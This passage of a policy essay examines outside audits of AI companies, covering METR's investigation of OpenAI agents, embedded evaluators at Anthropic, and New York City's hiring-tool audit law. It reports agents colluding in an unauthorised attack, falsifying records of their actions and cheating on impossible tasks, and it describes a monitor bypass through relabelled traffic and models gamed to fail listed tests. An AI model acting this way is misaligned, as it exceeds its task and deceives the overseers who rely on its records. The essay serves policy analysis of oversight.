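The table also shows that an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers does almost as well as one with 100 conversations and access to a single layer. If a developer refuses to open the model, a regulator could ask for many more conversations instead and lose little accuracy on this task. For Mistral, one of the four models, extra data could make up for the missing layers completely. In the manipulation task, an auditor who sees only yes or no can't make up for limited access this way, because extra queries add nothing.

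Goyal and colleagues plot these exchanges as level curves, where every combination of resources on a curve gives the same audit quality. If a curve includes one point with much access and little data and another with the reverse, the auditor can trade access for data, or data for access.

The curves don't show what resources a real audit would need. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five inputs, and the probes learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled correctly. A real auditor rarely has a large collection of confirmed lies from the model under audit. The curves also show whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, and an auditor wouldn't know which run that was.

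Lie detection also transferred poorly. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, the probes scored about 0.5 for two models. More data often made transfer slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the original lies. A high score on known lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch a new kind.

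"Computing power" also has a narrow meaning here, the size of the probe, so the small benefit of a larger probe doesn't conflict with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that models solve harder problems when testers give them more computing time. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary the length of the audit or give the probes the model's weights or training data, and that access may have been decisive in Anthropic's game.

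Another weakness of the manipulation task is that it assumes a developer who swaps the answer hands over the genuine internals behind the swapped answer, but a dishonest developer might fake those too. Goyal and colleagues reply that many layers are harder to fake consistently than a single output. An auditor who can run the model independently is better protected.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 led to a real investigation under tight limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

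- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the nature of the test contributed

OpenAI provided about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away. They also couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so they had to request data. This access doesn't fit neatly into any of Charnock and colleagues' levels, since it included detailed records but not the main model.

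Extra time made a clear difference. The original plan was for two days on site, and on the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, which let them check the company's selection instead of trusting it. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

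The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free computing credits. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

The investigators could still establish that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Some also tried falsifying the records of their own actions. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.

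The investigators couldn't rerun the main model with one condition changed, for example to see whether it would have attacked if its task had been possible. Järviniemi and colleagues could recreate the situation when they investigated Claude Mythos 5, because they still had the model. METR's agreement also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The agreement also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. The company had also missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both facts come from OpenAI's own report. The outside investigators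 hadn't seen that report before publication and, as Redwood Research points out, had no remit to check it. OpenAI says it brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The outside investigators therefore audited only the agents' behaviour, and a regulator couldn't use their findings to judge whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate or whether the company had complied with the law.

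OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and general terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, so the investigators' independence is especially important.

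### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify, unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe what a developer gives the auditor.

AAL-1 is the best current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all developers of advanced models. For the leading companies, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader assessment of risks across the company.

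At AAL-3, auditors would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Suppose a company reports 1,000 trials of a safety test with no failures. An auditor at the lowest level might accept the record and check whether the conclusion follows. With more access, the auditor could read the logs, question the staff who ran the trials and repeat some of the trials. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the logs were genuine and that the company hadn't left out trials with worse results. The Hugging Face investigators did some of this work when they traced messages back to their authors, but their investigation was much narrower than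 the company-wide assessment that AAL-2 calls for.

The levels don't prescribe particular tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and measures, partly to keep audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise", a danger Gebru and colleagues also saw in narrow tests. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. A developer can update a model or connect it to new tools within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose automated monitoring for fast changes, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and periodic deeper audits of slower-moving matters such as how the company is run.

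## Whether findings are independent and acted on

Suppose an auditor with good access finds that a chatbot will help a user make a weapon. If the company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor may play down the problem for fear of losing future work. If the contract lets the company veto publication, outsiders may never read the report. Even if the auditor publishes it, the company can leave the chatbot unchanged unless someone has the power to demand a response. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on the context of AI evaluations, argues that audits are effective only if the evaluations are rigorous and inform decisions.

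### How often companies respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) tries to measure what happens after outsiders report a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

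The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They looked for a company response to each of the 179. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

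Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of problems. A company may fix a fault quietly because an announcement would embarrass it or help attackers, or it may include the fix in its next model without crediting anyone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which had left some of AI agents' work unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The Belfer study's definition wouldn't count that fix if METR's report were the only public record of it.

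But the result would be reassuring only if secret repairs were very common. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of all the significant ones. A secret repair is also of little use to a regulator, who can't check whether it worked or whether the fault came back in the next model. The 86% figure is therefore better evidence about how accountable companies are than about how safe their models are.

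Governments rarely acted when the companies did not respond. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves, with no outsider involved. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in the rest, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

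Refusing payment from an AI company removes only some of an evaluator's conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for a large assessment in autumn 2026, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. SE Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

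A law could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legislative proposal from Anthropic that would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A separate system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't shop around for the most lenient one. This second part seems more important, because an evaluator has less to fear from writing a harsh report if the company can't choose a gentler evaluator next time.

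Anthropic's current arrangements fall short of full independence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If much of Anthropic's share goes to Accenture, the firm will have a valuable client to lose. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

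### Evaluators inside the company

The Accenture partnership grew out of a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever other companies did, and asked governments to require it of them.

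Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators are supposed to make some of those choices instead.

The terms cover three matters:

- **Access.** Evaluators get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.
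- **Publication.** They can publish what they find.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic can remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. It can't remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable.

In October, six METR staff moved into Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

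Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that the evaluators will get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither is reassured by the limits on redaction. Chiodo thinks that if a company's first proposal reserves the right to withhold information, the company has already failed on safety. Edwards expects politics and commerce to decide what is disclosed.

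The capture objection is serious, but keeping auditors at a distance also makes their work harder. Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors can get nothing done with a million documents and need access to people above all. It is hard to give them that access without letting them get to know the staff.

METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, shows what an auditor working outside the company can miss. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The employee could change a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model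 through an API would have had no reason to look for it.

Inside access can also expose differences between what a company believes and what it publishes. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement left out most of this uncertainty, though it was not false.

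METR then publicly disagreed with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So evaluators with a desk at the company can still criticise it, at least in their first few months, though capture would probably take longer to develop.

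Other industries have ways to slow assessors' loss of independence. Some senior bank examiners in the United States have to wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, and rotating staff between assessments so that friendships matter less. But with rotation, each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified to do the work. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings.

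### What redaction removed

The objection to redaction soon applied to a real case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

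The missing evidence matters because the published figures can be interpreted in more than one way. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Readers who can't see the rest of the evidence have to trust METR's judgement about how much weight to give each figure.

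Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Doing so protects its commercial position, but a company that wants the whole industry to slow down also has a safety reason to do it. Outsiders can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction, which is close to what Edwards feared.

The contract was also looser than Amodei's terms. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. The work began a month before Amodei's essay, which may explain the difference. However, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

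A regulator doesn't have to accept the same redactions as the public. The need to keep a training method secret from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from a government office that can protect confidential information. Charnock and colleagues propose sending a largely unredacted report to a government body in particularly serious cases, when the company has failed to deal with the problem. A law could go further and give the regulator the full report every time.

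### Requiring a response

Even a regulator with the full report may have no power to act on it, and a law that requires a company to test its AI may not require it to respond to the results. To change what happens after an alarming result, a law would have to specify which findings the company must respond to, how long it has, what counts as a response and who checks it.

A developer need not always fix a problem that evaluators report, because a model can do worse in tests than in use, as Hsu and Arnesen found. Charnock and colleagues' recommendations for embedded assessments allow for this. The developer would publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it accepts, how it plans to carry them out and why it rejects the others, and then report on its progress. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board.

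These recommendations are for voluntary arrangements, which explains why they go no further than the board for now. Developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can complain to the government. The public report on METR's first assessment at Anthropic described no formal procedure to follow if the company refused to fix what METR had found. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but it could have chosen not to.

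Inspectors in established industries have authority as well as access. American meat plants can't slaughter animals for food without a federal inspector present, so production stops if the inspector leaves, whereas Anthropic could carry on training its models if METR left. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but SE Gyges points out that bank supervisors have a regulator's authority behind them. The Belfer Center study makes a wider comparison with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

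A duty to respond could backfire on its own, because a company that must answer for every serious finding has a reason to avoid finding anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments already expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that others escape. Lawmakers would therefore need to require both the examination and the response. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. Such legislation would at least stop companies from opting out of scrutiny.

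Gabriel Alfour, co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies, even though experts' deep disagreement about the risk of extinction calls for caution. This danger is real if a company may proceed until an evaluator proves its model unsafe, because failing to find a dangerous ability is often weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the law instead required the company to show that its model was safe enough, an inconclusive result would count against release.

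The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment can miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A law that requires companies to hire an auditor but not to respond to the findings risks the last of these, because a company can cite the audit as proof of its diligence without fixing the faults it found.

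The warning about neglected harms applies to deciding which findings trigger a required response. The Belfer researchers used developers' safety frameworks to decide which findings were adverse, a sensible way to hold companies to their own standards. If a law did the same, a finding that a model rejects qualified women for jobs might require no response because the developer's framework didn't cover discrimination.

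## When a law names the test: New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some employers to hire an auditor for software that screens people for jobs and promotions, and it specifies the calculation the auditor must do. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and enforcement began in July 2023. There is now some evidence of what companies do when a law names a test, evidence that Gebru and colleagues didn't have for their third premise.

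### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses AI or statistics to produce a score, label or recommendation, if the output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, later adopted a rule that this phrase applies only when the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law applies if a recruiter gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but generally not if all three count equally.

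An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the rule doesn't stop the employer or vendor from choosing the auditor.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

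$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the first group's ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Black women. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median applicant.

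The employer then has to post a summary on its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty under this law and can keep using the tool. A sample audit in the city's rules for the law, for software that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a claim under them.

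### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool chooses people who are good at the job. Software that picked names at random would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1 if enough people applied. A reader who takes a high ratio as proof that a tool is fair and sensible misjudges the ratio's construct validity.

The audits don't have to cover disabled, older or pregnant applicants as groups. A tool that scores video interviews could mark down everyone with a speech impairment and still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

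The ratio also doesn't show why a tool selects one group less often than another. A tool might select women less often because it penalises something irrelevant, such as having attended a women's college, or because fewer of the women who applied have a licence the job requires. The employer should fix the tool in the first case, but in the second it might do better to advertise more widely.

For scoring tools, the median can hide differences among the applicants with the highest scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. This is a practical problem because employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, their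 study of the audits published under the law.

Small groups make the ratio unstable. The 0.33 in the sample audit comes from 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had, the ratio would have been 0.44. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still report its numbers. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

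### Screening applicants with a chatbot

Suppose an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to read each CV and recommend whether to interview the applicant. The law applies if the employer relies on the recommendation heavily enough. If the chatbot only summarises each CV for a recruiter to read, the law probably doesn't apply, because a summary isn't a score, label, recommendation or ranking. Yet a summary that left out an applicant's best qualification could do as much harm as a low score.

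In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each have the skills listed in the advertisement. Five of the skilled men and 23 of the skilled women have taken time out of work. The chatbot follows its instructions perfectly.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone with the advertised skills | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
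| Select everyone with the advertised skills and no gaps in employment | 45 | 27 | 0.6 |

Both rows use the same model. An audit based on the shorter instruction would report a ratio of 1.0, but a recruiter could add the words about gaps the next day, and the next audit might not be due for a year. The chatbot's developer could also update the model before then. Even with the same model and prompt, answers can vary, as Encarnación and colleagues found when they repeated benchmark questions.

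An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose other employers have used the chatbot to screen 5,000 men and 5,000 women and selected half of each group. If our employer adds its 200 applicants, screened with the instruction about gaps, the combined ratio is 2,527/2,545, or 0.99. The employer could publish this figure even though its own ratio is 0.6.

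Pooling employers' data is already a problem for specialised hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Several employers using tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports that probably shared some results. Pooled data would be even less informative for a general chatbot, because each employer writes its own prompts.

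### What employers published

In 2024, Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites for the required documents and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. They called this "null compliance". PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal was meant to cover most such tools, and some employers claimed theirs fell outside the final definition.

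Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US, had posted one. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, but some of it may only store CVs, a use the law doesn't cover.

Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in the published reports they examined were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts the audit in the 53%.

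Missing data makes all of these ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. In the earlier example, the tool selected 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in the other, a ratio of 0.6. If there were also 40 applicants whose group nobody recorded, all of them could belong to the less selected group. If the tool had rejected all 40, that group's rate would be 30/140 and the ratio would fall to 0.43. If it had selected them all, the rate would be 70/140 and the ratio would rise to 1.

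Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contained little information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The rule requires an explanation of how the auditor obtained test data, but doesn't require the data to resemble real applicants.

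Nearly every audit gave figures only for the groups listed in the law, although the rule describes its calculations as a minimum. This is the best evidence that companies stop at the required test, but it covers only what they published. Companies may have tested more in private, and some might have tested nothing without the law.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to automate the required tests. The software should make audits cheaper, which is one advantage of a fixed method, but it also makes doing only the required minimum easier. They also list weaknesses in the law's metrics and in the groups the law covers.

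The law has no pass mark, but it still let some companies advertise that their tools had passed. These companies claimed much more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues also found one auditor that declared tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

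### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

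The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes. Applicants may know that software screened them only because the employer sent the required notice, so if the employer ignores the law, they have little reason to suspect anything. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices but doesn't mention low ratios, which the law allows.

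The department was also badly equipped for the job. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. The city's technology office could have helped, but DLA Piper reports that the department didn't consult it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

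Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. An employer that used such a tool every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,500, but the fines do little to deter employers if nobody is likely to notice the violations. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

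The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who favours tougher enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the department's early cases under Levine, none of which concerns Local Law 144. In one, the department won a judgment, with more than $2.2 million in penalties, against an employment agency that charged jobseekers illegal fees. The department can therefore win large cases, but jobseekers may never find out that software rejected them, whereas they know when they have paid a fee.

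Enforcement may increase. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had more money and staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The law's requirements appear unchanged. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) plans new consumer rules on hidden fees and subscriptions, but no change to the rule on hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties.

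### A narrow test and a loose scope

The impact ratio is too narrow to show that a hiring tool is fair, as Gebru and colleagues would have expected. But its narrowness doesn't explain why so few employers published one. If the Council had let employers choose any suitable method to show that their tools didn't discriminate, but had kept its definition of a covered tool, an employer that gave the software's score no more weight than each interview could still have published nothing. If the Council had instead kept the ratio and covered every tool that influences hiring, there would probably have been many more audits, but they still wouldn't have covered disability.

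Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* suggests that changes to state law may bring more claims over practices that affect groups unequally, including the use of AI in hiring. A published ratio of 0.6 would help anyone making such a claim. Employers with the lowest ratios therefore have the most to gain from not publishing an audit, so the published audits may make hiring tools as a whole look fairer than they are.

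The Center for Democracy and Technology also blames the law's scope, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Employers avoided the audit by using the discretion the law gave them, which is a problem for people who want open duties. The law didn't completely fix the audit method either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose this.

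In the law's defense, it produced public figures where there had been none. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Because the audits used the same formula and groups, Gerchick and colleagues could combine all 116 in one data set. More than half contained a ratio below 0.8. Companies might not have revealed such ratios if they could have chosen their own measure.

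A fixed formula also makes mistakes easier to find. The formula divides by the rate for the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Auditors had evidently disagreed about which group to use for comparison. This made the figures less comparable, but anyone who knew the formula could see the error. The Comptroller's staff also had specific requirements to check the 32 audits against. They would have found it harder to judge whether a company had met a general duty to be fair.

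The city could fix several of the law's faults without giving up the ratio. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend tests that cover more groups and a central public register that keeps every audit. A register could also help with the scope problem if employers had to file an explanation whenever they decided a hiring tool was exempt.

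## Six ways to write a scrutiny requirement

New York's law fixed a calculation and left employers to decide whether it applied to them. The last premise in the argument reconstructed from Gebru and colleagues' brief is that lawmakers can do the reverse, imposing a firm duty while leaving the method open, and that regulators can still enforce that duty. Whether regulators can enforce it depends a great deal on how lawmakers write it.

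Suppose lawmakers want developers to show that a new model doesn't give serious help with cyberattacks. They could require this in at least six ways (the numbers in the table are invented).

| Form | What the law might require | Who chooses the method | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed test | Run the model on 50 listed hacking tasks, with the tools and time limits stated. Don't release it if it completes more than five. | Lawmakers | Skipping the test, changing the procedure or releasing a model that failed |
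| Required outcome | The model must not raise a novice's chance of breaking into a defended network by more than one percentage point. | The company chooses the safeguards, and the regulator chooses how to measure the result | Exceeding the limit |
| Required process | Identify how attackers could use the model, plan tests and safeguards, carry out the plan, keep records and revise the plan after incidents. | The company | Leaving out a step or not following the plan |
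| General principle | Keep the risk of serious help with cyberattacks acceptably low. | The company | Running a risk that a regulator or court judges unacceptable |
| Safety case | Submit a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release, and wait for the regulator to accept it. | The company | Releasing the model without an accepted case, or submitting false evidence |
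| Power to examine | Let the regulator examine the model by any suitable means, and obey its orders. | The regulator | Refusing access, misleading the examiners or disobeying an order |

A flexible scrutiny requirement specifies what a company must show, who it must show it to and what access they get, but leaves the test method open. The safety case comes closest, although the version in the table would need a clause on access. The general principle also leaves the method open, but it doesn't specify who gets to see the evidence.

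### How a company could comply on paper

A company could satisfy any of the six while its model still helped attackers. If the law prescribed a test, the company could train the model to fail or refuse tasks like the 50 on the list. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives Volkswagen as an example of a company gaming a rule. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner than they did on the road.

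If the law required an outcome, the company could run a trial too small to detect an increase in attackers' success. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a developer could honestly report "no significant effect" from a trial like that.

A company can game a required process by paying consultants for a plan that its engineers never read. Under a general principle, the company could publish a policy promising to keep risks low and wait for somebody to prove that it hadn't done so. A safety case could run to hundreds of pages and still depend on one untested claim, for example that outsiders can't remove the safeguards. Under a power to examine, the company doesn't have to do anything until the regulator uses the power, and it can then hand over a million documents without providing anyone who can explain them.

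### When planning duties work

Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have long experience with required processes. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares these with two older kinds of rule. A technology-based rule specifies which equipment or steps a company must use, and a performance-based rule sets a result it must achieve. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. In this scheme, a compulsory safety test with a pass mark is a performance-based rule, because the score stands in for the result the public cares about.

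Technology-based rules suit industries in which companies work in similar ways and the technology changes slowly. Performance-based rules suit problems where the government can cheaply measure the result or a close substitute for it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based rules is strong where neither condition holds. Food plants, for example, vary widely, and inspectors can't see or smell most bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore issued rules requiring each meat plant to identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each critical point, monitor those points, and record what the plant does when something goes wrong.

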